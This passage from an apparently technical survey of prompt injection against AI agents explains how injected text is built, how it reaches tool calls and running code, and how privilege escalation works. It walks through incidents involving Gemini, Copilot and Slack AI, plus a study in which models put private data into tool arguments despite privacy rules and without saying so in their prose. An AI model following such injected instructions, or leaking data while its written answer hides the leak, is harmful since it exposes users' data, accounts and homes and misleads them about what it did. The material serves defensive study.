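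The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Suppose a model never obeys anything in an email. The piano seller can no longer order it to forward the calendar. But if the user asks the assistant to arrange collection and the seller's email gives a false address, the assistant will send the van there without following any instruction from the seller. Reliably separating instructions from data is still an open engineering problem, and nothing published so far rules out a solution. Building an agent that always acts correctly on what strangers tell it is much harder, and the pessimists have the stronger argument there, except where the agent can check a claim against a source the attacker doesn't control.

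Neither goal has been reached in deployed products. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, told a conference in June 2026 that there was still no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries within the token sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel advises organisations to put more effort into limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

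### Six ways of constructing an injected text

As long as models lack a firm boundary between instructions and data, defenders have to deal with the attacks themselves. The number of possible injected texts is enormous, but Damianakis and Psounis argue that the ones that work follow a few patterns. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas (not to be confused with MITRE's ATLAS), appeared in October 2026 and sorts injected text by how the attacker constructed it. It does not sort by how the text reached the model, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the wording.

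They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text could change the model's response. To answer this, they describe how a model handles an instruction as six decisions, and each class of attack interferes with one of them. This is a simplified account of behaviour, and they do not claim that the architecture contains six such steps.

| Class | Decision it acts on | Property it exploits | Defences that target it |
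|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks against others | Trained instruction-following and weak separation from data | Detecting drift from the user's task; instruction-hierarchy training |
| Structural spoofing | Who the text came from | Trained trust in the format of a conversation | Delimiting and marking data; sending instructions and data in separate structured fields |
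| Obfuscation | How to read the text | Checks cover mostly plain text, but the model can read much more | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encoded or improbable strings |
| Social engineering | Whether there is good reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, learned from human writing, and trained helpfulness | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
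| Scenario framing | What situation the request belongs to | Compliance that depends on the trained assistant role, and skill at role-play | Training for consistent behaviour in any frame; limits on personas |
| Output coercion | What form the response takes | Trained response formats and the tendency to continue a response once begun | Checks on output; limits on dictating how a response begins; validating its format |

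Suppose again that the piano seller wants the user's calendar. A bare request for it is only instruction manipulation. If the seller formats the request to look like a message from the application, that is structural spoofing. Claiming in ordinary prose to be the user's colleague is social engineering, because it offers a reason to comply. Telling the assistant that it is playing a game is scenario framing, and demanding a reply in a form that leaves no room for a refusal is output coercion. Encoding the request to disguise it is obfuscation.

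The distinctions between some families are subtle. A person who claims a role is using social engineering, but one who assigns a role to the model is using scenario framing. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, while forbidding a refusal without argument is output coercion. PIAtlas doesn't count white text on a white background as obfuscation, because the text is hidden only from people and the model receives ordinary words. MITRE does count this kind of hiding, so the number of "obfuscated" attacks will differ between the two schemes.

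Distinguishing these classes helps defenders because each calls for a different countermeasure. Marking the seller's email as data makes it harder for the seller to pass it off as a system message, but is much less effective against an email that gives a plausible reason, in plain prose, to follow its instructions. Decoding text before filtering it helps only if the seller has encoded the instructions.

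### How often each class appears

To see how the classes occur in practice, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of attacks. They removed exact duplicates from the 868,374 records, leaving 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and labelled 8,663 of these. Of those, 4,663 are curated templates (attacks with the specific request taken out) from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

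A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. Damianakis then labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers. Their class labels matched closely, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for the differences changes each class's share of the curated templates by at most two percentage points. Because there was only one human labeller, the study can't show whether a second person would draw the boundaries in the same places.

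They also mapped thirteen named incidents, disclosed between 2024 and 2026, in products from companies such as Microsoft, GitHub, Slack, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table leaves out techniques that appeared only in later variants of an attack.

| Class | Share of curated templates | Disclosed incidents, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 5 |
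| Social engineering | 29.5% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 2 |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 1 |

Nearly all injections use instruction manipulation, almost by definition, since every injection has to contain a request. The median curated template uses two classes, and about 77% use one or two. Of the thirteen incidents, four used instruction manipulation alone, six used two classes and three used three. In EchoLeak, one of the six, the author addressed the instructions to the human recipient (instruction manipulation) and added a pretext for not mentioning the email (social engineering).

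These incidents suggest that a damaging attack does not need sophisticated wording. In many of them, the delivery was the ingenious part, such as a comment that reviewers never see or an image address that carries data out, and PIAtlas deliberately does not cover delivery. A defender who studied only the wording of EchoLeak would learn little about the approved Microsoft service that let the data leave. There are also only thirteen incidents, mostly from systems connected to tools.

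The percentages for curated templates show what dataset builders chose to write and don't measure how dangerous each class is. Agent Security Bench alone supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and almost none of these use social engineering. Without that benchmark, the share of templates with social engineering would rise from 29.5% to about 52%. Attackers who faced a live defence in LLMail-Inject used a markedly different mix of classes, and several widely used benchmarks omit some classes.

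Damianakis and Psounis describe six classes as a working number. They would add another if attacks turned up that worked through a different part of the text, did not fit as a technique of an existing class, recurred in at least three independent sources and needed their own defence. They tested this by comparing PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as delivery or the attacker's goal. None needed a seventh class. The test is somewhat lenient, because they sorted the categories themselves and could exclude a category by judging that it described something else.

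The number of classes could also fall, because Damianakis and Psounis would merge two if models turned out to handle both in one decision. Work on role confusion gives a reason to suspect that models do this with structural spoofing and social engineering. PIAtlas separates a false source shown through tags from one claimed in prose, but Ye and colleagues found that tags, writing style and even a plain statement about who is speaking all affect the same internal representation of the speaker. If that holds across models, some of the attacks PIAtlas classes as social engineering work by changing the apparent source of the text, and a defence that marks only the structure of the context would miss them.

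## Execution: from injected text to tool calls and running code

Injected text can mislead a model, but the model outputs only text, which causes harm when a person believes it or a program acts on it. In an agent, the program acts by reading results and calling tools in a loop, and an attack can fail at any point in that loop.

### The agent loop under attack

The email assistant is again proposing a free afternoon to the piano seller, whose message now also asks for a copy of the user's calendar. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives a notation for what happens next. In slightly simplified form, $M$ is the model, $u$ is the user's request, and $c_i$ and $o_i$ are the tool call at step $i$ and its result. If the result at step $t$ contains injected text, marked here with a prime, the next call is

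$$c'_{t+1} = M\big(u, (c_1, o_1), \dots, (c_t, o'_t)\big)$$

The model and the user's request are the same as before, but one altered result has changed the next call. The seller receives the calendar only if five conditions hold.

Injected text can only affect an agent that fetches it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a trial in which the user asked about the week's meetings and the injected text was in the result of a contact lookup. The agent answered from the calendar alone, so it never read the text. When the researchers put the text in the calendar result instead, the same question led the agent to send an email to the attacker's address.

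The injected text then has to enter the model's context. An application that extracted only the price and collection address from the advertisement would drop the seller's extra sentence, but many applications pass on everything. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which reports security tests of the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code, describes how the editor adds each tool's output to the conversation history and sends it all back to the model.

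Next, the injected text has to change the model's plan. GitHub's tester found that models often did not follow injected instructions straight away, but still misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in mid-2025. VS Code also used a setting that makes a model's responses to the same prompt more consistent. This helps programmers, but also makes an attack that has worked once more likely to work again.

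The model also needs a tool that can do what the attacker wants, and it must fill in the arguments correctly. In this example, it has to look up the calendar and then send an email with the seller's address in one field and the calendar in another. Since this takes two calls, the model has to keep following the seller's instructions for another turn of the loop.

Finally, the application has to carry out the call. Ordinary code decides whether to run it, change it, ask the user or refuse. VS Code, for example, reads project files without asking but requires the user's agreement before it installs an extension.

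If $p_i$ is the probability that condition $i$ holds once the earlier ones have, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\, p_5$$

If each probability were 80%, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model resisted the injected text or the agent seldom read it.

Some attacks also stop partway, so *DefenseComposer* (2026) separately records whether the attacker achieved the exact goal, whether the agent finished the user's task, and which calls changed something outside the model. If the assistant emailed the calendar to a mistyped address, the seller's attack would count as a failure, but the log would still show that the email was sent. The log alone is not enough to identify an attack, because users also ask agents to send emails and edit files.

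### Four outcomes

An injected text can lead to four kinds of outcome, which differ in who or what carries them out.

| Outcome | What carries it out | Example | Closest ATLAS entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed answer | The user, by believing it | A summary calls an overpriced piano a bargain | AML.T0067 |
| Data sent out | The program that displays the answer, or a tool that passes its arguments to someone else | An image address or an email contains the user's calendar | AML.T0077, AML.T0086 |
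| An action in a connected service | The service that receives the tool call | A calendar service deletes a meeting | AML.T0053 |
| Running code | An interpreter, which is a program that runs commands | A developer's computer installs unwanted software | AML.T0053 |

Injected text can change a model's answer without any tool calls, in which case the damage depends on what the user does next. MITRE includes altered links, citations and suggested next steps in this entry because they can all make a false answer look trustworthy.

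Data can leave without a tool call if the program showing the answer loads images automatically, as in EchoLeak. In June 2024 Willison reported that GitHub had stopped its Copilot Chat assistant from showing images from untrusted sites. A year later, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher found a way to leak source code and secrets from private projects through GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub then turned off images in Copilot Chat completely, which closed this route however the injected text was worded.

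Connected services and interpreters differ mainly in how much one tool can do. A calendar service offers a few operations, such as creating, moving and deleting events. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so connecting one gives the model a practically unlimited range of actions. Brodt and colleagues therefore list code execution as an outcome only for applications whose tools can run system commands. The model does not have to write the harmful code itself. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes attacks in which the agent only has to run a file that already contains the harmful behaviour.

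### Private data in the arguments of a legitimate call

An agent can also leak data while making the tool call its user wanted. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this by asking models to prepare a product offer. The context contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the models were not authorised to pass on. It usually also contained a memo, standing in for the attacker's text, that presented these details as required for the task.

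The researchers combined six levels of pressure from the memo with four levels of privacy rule and ran each combination once on each of five models, making 120 sessions. They counted a leak when at least one of the four details appeared word for word in the arguments of the proposed call. The table gives the number of leaks in each group of six sessions.

| Model | No stated rule | General rule to minimise data | Ban on the four details | Ban that overrides memos | Total, of 24 |
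|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All models, of 30 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 60 of 120 |

Half of the sessions leaked, with rates from 20.8% to 75.0% depending on the model. When the prompt stated a privacy rule, 40 of 90 sessions still leaked. Sessions that leaked revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details. The strictest rule stopped the leaks in both DeepSeek models, but the three Claude models still leaked in eight of 18 sessions.

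The models' accompanying text did not reliably show what they had put in the tool-call arguments. The researchers searched for wording about making an exception to the rules, but found none in the 26 sessions in which the two DeepSeek models leaked. A user who saw only the written answer could easily have missed these leaks.

The study measured what models proposed to send. The researchers captured every call on their own computer and sent nothing, so the leaks they counted meet the loop's conditions only up to the fourth. The figures are also too rough to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate partly because the software could recover arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses, so the other ten could not count as leaks.

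It is also unclear how many of the leaks the memo caused, because the published results do not separate the levels of pressure. The lowest level had no memo, only empty fields for the personal details, so some models may simply have filled in a form. That would also be a privacy problem, and an attacker could exploit it with very mild wording.

### Why the connected tools limit the harm

Let $A$ be the set of actions that an application will carry out at the model's request, and $A^*$ the set of all sequences of those actions. For any injected text $x$,

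$$\text{harm}(x) \le \max_{a \in A^*} \text{harm}(a)$$

Better wording can bring an attacker closer to the maximum on the right but cannot raise it. If the developer removes the email tool, no wording will make the assistant send an email. A filter that recognises certain phrases cannot guarantee this against new wording. Giving the assistant more capabilities can raise the maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the attack surface grows with an agent's capability, since a more capable agent may read dozens of tool results in one task.

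The formula uses sequences because actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. Reading a calendar is harmless if the agent cannot send anything, and sending email is much less dangerous if the agent cannot read private data. The arguments passed to a tool also matter. Dong and colleagues' models leaked data through a tool they were supposed to use, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped the leak, but a check on which data may go to which destination could have.

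The developer also has to know what is in $A$, which is harder than reading a list of tools. A developer may overlook, for example, that displaying an image can send data if someone puts the data in the image's address. Two attacks that researchers published in August 2025 exploited this kind of mistake, in which an assistant could do more than its designers had intended.

### Calendar invitations and connected homes

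Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to share something with them, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar could automatically add a stranger's invitation.

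In the attacks on connected homes, the injected text was in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini's calendar component fetched the titles and passed them to the main model, which plans the work and calls the other components. After the user's next ordinary message, the main model called the Google Home component, and Google Home switched on the lights or the boiler, or opened the windows.

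Google had tried to separate these components by letting only the main model start other components and by keeping each component's context private. But the calendar component had to pass the titles to the main model to answer the user's question, so the injected text reached the main model through a channel Google had intended to be open.

On Android phones, the attack could also reach other applications. Gemini could open web addresses, and some addresses make the phone start an installed application. The researchers used this to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and to send meeting titles to an outside server through the browser. MITRE now includes applications that an agent opens indirectly in this way in its entry for tool invocation, and warns that opening them like this may bypass the usual confirmation.

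#### The threat assessment

The researchers assessed 14 threats, from offensive messages to stolen email. They filmed demonstrations, but in their paper they took the disinformation case from earlier work and presented phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

Their method adapts a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of a threat is its worst score for financial, operational, safety or privacy damage. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the user's involvement, where higher scores mean an easier attack. Most of the threats score

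$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

This is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". The researchers then repeated the calculation, assuming that Google had adopted defences they proposed, such as isolating components and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data.

| Risk | Threats without the defences | Threats with the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
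| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The four threats rated critical were video streaming, opening the windows, stealing email and the worm. The paper reports that 73% of threats were rated high or above, but the figure from its list is ten of 14, or 71%.

The improvement in the right-hand column rests on a judgement about how hard the defences would be to defeat. The researchers assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced expertise, inside knowledge and months of preparation, which lowers the likelihood score to

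$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

The category "unlikely" ends at 1.2. If any of these scores were one point higher, the risk of secret video streaming would return from medium to high. The researchers did not test the assumption by attacking a defended system.

"Likelihood" here also means how easily someone could carry out the attack, not how often anyone tries. The researchers' scores are therefore compatible with Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, which describes indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare".

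#### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June it published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). According to the researchers, the protections in that post were ineffective or not yet in place during their tests.

In a statement that the paper reproduces, Google thanks the researchers but calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The company still treated the report as urgent. It required the user's confirmation for more sensitive actions, including control of devices, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. All users had the new protections before the researchers published.

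Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that the wider problem of indirect prompt injection is not the kind "you 'solve' and move on".

### CVE-2025-53773: from a project file to running code

In the second case, an attack on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code inside a programmer's editor, ended with commands running on a developer's computer. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that the injected text could arrive in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue (a public report of a bug or request) or a tool's result. When the developer asked Copilot about the content, Copilot read the injected text and acted on it. In the process, the application lost an approval step that should have let the developer stop the commands. The commands then ran with no further decision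 by the developer, and the demonstrations went as far as connecting the computer to a remote-control server.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking the problem, and at least two other researchers had found it independently. The company fixed it in its monthly security release on 12 August 2025 and published *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) the same day. This record rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 as the fixed version. A day later, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation.

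Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection. The usual fix for command injection, like the one for SQL injection, does not work for language models. According to GitHub, the VS Code fixes instead set tighter limits on what the agent can do without asking the user.

### Why coding assistants are frequent targets

Coding assistants combine three things an attacker needs. They read text written by outsiders, because anyone can usually open an issue on a public project or propose a change to its code. They can reach private source code and credentials, such as the tokens that identify a developer to GitHub. They can also run commands, because they have to run a program to test it. The piano seller could at worst obtain the user's mail and calendar and send messages in the user's name, but an attacker can use a coding assistant to take control of the whole computer.

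In tests of VS Code, GitHub found several ways to combine these abilities. In two of them, the user asked Copilot about an issue, and Copilot read an access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without asking for confirmation. The two tools for opening web pages were less restricted than their designers intended, so GitHub changed both to ask before opening an unfamiliar address. A stolen token is especially useful to an attacker because it can work from another computer without further help from the model.

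Removing one of the three abilities would block many of these attacks, but developers use coding assistants because the assistants can read a bug report, find the relevant private code and test a fix. GitHub also points out that asking the user to approve every call would be tedious, so it lets some tools run automatically. In the tests on VS Code, the tester looked for automatic calls that could do damage before anyone had a chance to refuse.

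## Privilege escalation: using permissions the attacker does not have

When an agent carries out an attacker's request, it uses permissions that the attacker lacks. Security writers call this privilege escalation, but they also use the term for two other things. This is one reason they disagree about whether a given attack involved privilege escalation.

### Three meanings of privilege

Brodt and colleagues call jailbreaking "privilege escalation" because a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the usual sense. The privilege is the ability to make the model do what its training or system prompt rules out. An injection can gain this privilege without giving the attacker any further access. The piano seller's email, for example, jailbreaks the assistant but gives the seller no access to anything, because the assistant has no tools.

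Other writers use "privilege" to mean the rank of an instruction's source. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes system prompts as "higher-privilege instructions" than a user's message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual ranking, in which tool results come last, and shows that the software around a model can itself raise the rank of an outsider's text. If an application mislabelled the seller's email as a message from the user, the email would rise in rank, but the assistant's tools and safety training would not change.

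The third meaning is the traditional one, the permissions of the accounts and tools that the agent uses. When the assistant forwards the calendar, the seller gains use of the user's account. The application still labels the email as data, and forwarding a calendar is ordinary office work that safety training does not forbid.

MITRE ATLAS's privilege escalation category covers both getting a model to do something it would otherwise refuse and using permissions the attacker does not have. The forwarded calendar therefore counts as privilege escalation in ATLAS, but under Brodt and colleagues' definition it counts only if the attacker had to overcome a refusal by the model.

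Safety training affects which requests the model will carry out, and labelling the parts of the context affects how much priority it gives to instructions in each part. Neither defence changes what the user's mail account can do.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, programs misused permissions that other people had given them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there.

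The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission before letting it overwrite the bills.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could block writes outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block debugging output to its own directory, but some people might legitimately have access to it. It could reject the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources,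 the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using.

His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the debugging information using only that capability. Customers without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

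An email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. When it forwards the calendar to the piano seller, the calendar service checks that the assistant's credential is valid and that the account may read the calendar, and the mail service checks that the account may send mail. Every check passes because the assistant holds the user's authority, and none of them tests who asked for the calendar to be forwarded.

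*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of common software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call, such as the amount or the receiving account. In a test on a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The call was fixed in advance to stand in for the output of a deceived model. It was in the right format, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the merchant's. Developers can add the missing check themselves.

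#### Where the comparison with Hardy's compiler breaks down

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and Hardy's case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority may come through a chain of people, companies, programs and other agents. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's customer typed a file name into a field meant for file names. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that the ambiguity in Hardy's case was about whom the compiler was serving, while with an agent it is about what the user intended.

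These differences make Hardy's remedy harder to apply. Capabilities work if the program can match each one to the right request, and the compiler could do this because the customer's file name came in separately. An agent has to work out what the user wants from text that mixes the user's request with other content. If the user grants it a capability to send one email, the agent may still take the address from the seller's instructions.

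### What an attacker can reach

Suppose that the piano seller and the assistant have these permissions:

$$P_{\text{seller}} = \{\text{send mail to the user}\}$$

$$P_{\text{agent}} = \{\text{read mail},\ \text{read files},\ \text{send mail}\}$$

Without the assistant, the seller can only write to the user and hope. With it, the seller may be able to use everything in $P_{\text{agent}}$, if the model follows the injected text. Let $N(h)$ be the set of the agent's permissions that a harm $h$ requires. The harm is possible only if

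$$N(h) \subseteq P_{\text{agent}}$$

Every $N(h)$ here includes reading mail, because the seller's text can enter the system only through mail. The table shows what happens to each of four harms when the developer removes one permission.

| Harm | Permissions required | Without reading mail | Without reading files | Without sending mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller obtains the user's mail | Read mail, send mail | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
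| The seller obtains the user's files | All three | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| A colleague receives a false message in the user's name | Read mail, send mail | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| The user receives a false summary | Read mail | Prevented | Possible | Possible |

Removing the permission to read mail prevents every attack but leaves the user without an email assistant. Removing access to files protects only the files. Removing the permission to send mail is the best trade-off of the three, because it stops both thefts and the false message while still letting the user ask for drafts and send them manually.

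A developer might prefer to restrict sending rather than remove it. If the assistant could reply only to the person who wrote the message, the stolen files would still reach the seller, who wrote it. Allowing the assistant to write only to colleagues would keep the files away from the seller but would still permit the false message.

The table is accurate only if the list of permissions behind it is complete. If data can also leave through an image address, as in EchoLeak, removing the mail tool no longer prevents the thefts. If the user saves attachments from strangers among the files, an assistant that cannot read mail can still read injected text there.

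Siu and colleagues represent permissions as a graph, with an arrow from one party to another if the first may access or influence the second. No arrow leads from the seller to the user's files, but the seller may write to the mailbox, the agent may read the mailbox, and the agent may read the files. An access check examines only one of these steps at a time, and each step is permitted.

### The lethal trifecta

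Willison reduces this analysis to a rule that users can apply without a table. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Willison addresses the warning particularly to people who connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside services. Vendors fixed almost all the cases he had collected by June 2025, usually by closing the route by which data left, but no vendor can do that for a combination of tools the user has assembled. A single tool can also supply all three elements. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues written by anyone, read private projects, and publish proposed code changes. Willison's later cases, which he tags "lethal-trifecta", include one from 2025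 involving Google's Antigravity, a programming environment. A web page led its agent to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser.

The rule describes theft well, but many other harms need fewer elements.

| Harm | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing mail, files or credentials | Needed | Needed | Needed |
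| Sending a false message to a colleague | Needed | Not needed | Needed, but only to the colleague |
| Deleting files | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Redirecting a payment | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unlocking a door | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Misleading the user | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

To delete the user's files, an agent needs permission to change them, but it doesn't have to read them or reveal their contents. A payment agent contacts only the outside service it is supposed to use, and the attacker profits from the payment itself. Mellafe Zuvic also ran a simulated payment agent on two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, with an injected text that imitated ordinary business fraud. Both models attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and the payout did not require any private data to leave the system.

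Willison presents the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, so these harms don't refute it. But a developer who removes one element and declares the agent safe has misread the rule, because an agent with no private data and no internet access can still wipe a disk. Untrusted content is the only element common to every row. It is also the hardest to remove, because email assistants and browser agents exist to read what strangers have written.

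"Outside" should include anyone who isn't entitled to the data, even within the same company. If an assistant copies a confidential document into a shared folder, an attacker at the company can get it without any external communication.

### Slack AI, August 2024

A flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging service, had all three elements, though two were easy to miss. Slack AI answered a user's questions by searching messages in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the company's workspace, including those the user had never joined.

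*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the AI testing company PromptArmor, describes how a member of a Slack workspace could steal data from another member's private channel. A developer keeps an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, in a private channel. The attacker cannot read that channel but can create a public one with no other members and post injected text there. When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both messages and puts them in the same context. The model follows the attacker's text and presents a link whose address contains the key. If the developer clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's website.

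In the Slack AI attack, the untrusted content came from a colleague's account rather than a stranger's, and the victim had to click a link for the data to leave. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, found the attack "a little hard to follow", perhaps because the attacker never gains access to the private channel. Slack AI read the channel at the developer's request and with the developer's permission. But the attacker could keep using the stolen key without Slack AI, as with the stolen GitHub tokens.

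The developer in PromptArmor's demonstration would have had trouble tracing the leak, because Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which needed no private data, Slack AI showed a phishing link to a user who had asked for a summary of someone's messages, but this time it cited the attacker's channel.

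PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. After asking for more information, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, and called this "intended behavior". On 20 August, PromptArmor published its account and Slack released a patch. Slack (2024) said on 21 August that someone with an existing account in the workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

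Slack's first reply described its access rules accurately: the developer was entitled to see both the attacker's public message and the key. But Slack considered each access separately, as Tymshare's operating system had done, and the harm came from letting the attacker's message control what happened to the key. Slack also fairly described the circumstances as limited, since the attack needed an account and a click. PromptArmor worried that attackers would soon no longer need an account, because Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files on 14 August and an employee might upload a document written by an outsider. PromptArmor had tested the product before that change and did not try this route.

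### Escalation between users and between agents

So far the attacker has borrowed the permissions of one user through one agent. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a paper from January 2026 that proposes an access control system for agents, cover a wider range of cases with one definition. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request $q$. An action $\tau$ is then a privilege escalation if

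$$\tau \notin T_q$$

If the user asks for a summary of the newest message, $T_q$ contains only the action of reading that message, so forwarding the calendar is an escalation. Tool calls and messages to other agents are both actions, and a call with the wrong arguments counts as a different action.

The definition is convenient because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the agent to act. It is also very broad. An injected text that made the assistant check the weather would count, even though the attacker would gain no useful permission. Nobody can write down $T_q$ in advance for most requests, so Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that knows it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "privilege escalation" more narrowly, for an agent that obtains or uses permissions beyond those its task requires. It treats the confused deputy, an agent that uses legitimate authority in an unintended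 way, as a separate threat. The two overlap whenever a deceived agent also goes beyond its task, as the forwarding assistant does. If the user asks the assistant to send a document and the injected text changes only the address, the assistant is a confused deputy but has not escalated its privileges.

Ji and colleagues start from four forms of escalation that security researchers know from multi-user computers and Android phones. In the table, the examples of a guest and a lock agent come from their experiments, and the other two agent examples are illustrations.

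| Form | In ordinary computing | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | An ordinary user gains an administrator's rights | A guest gets a home assistant to open a door that only the owner may open |
| Horizontal | One user reaches another user's data | A customer gets a support agent to reveal another customer's order |
| Confused deputy | An app without location access obtains the location through an app that has it | A search agent gets a lock agent to unlock a door |
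| Collusion | One app reads credentials and passes them to another that has internet access | An agent that reads files passes their contents to one that sends mail |

Splitting an assistant into two agents may not stop an attacker, because the agents can collude. If one agent can read files and another can send mail, neither can steal a file alone, but injected text that reaches the first may get it to have the second mail a file out. The split helps only if something controls what passes between them.

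#### Guests and owners

Ji and colleagues simulated a smart home in which guests could leave messages, but only the owner could have the assistant open the front door or grant someone access. In one test, they combined a guest's instruction with the owner's request to hear recent messages and gave both as one input to a model trained to resist injections. They report that the attack remained feasible but give no success rate. The test was also difficult because a model has little basis for distinguishing two people's words once an application has merged them.

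A subtler attack succeeded against a system that fixes the order of its tool calls before it reads any outside text. The owner asked it to grant access to a daughter, whose identification number was in a recent message. The system followed its plan to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different number, so the system gave the attacker access. The added text changed an argument in a planned call without adding any calls.

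#### One agent instructing another

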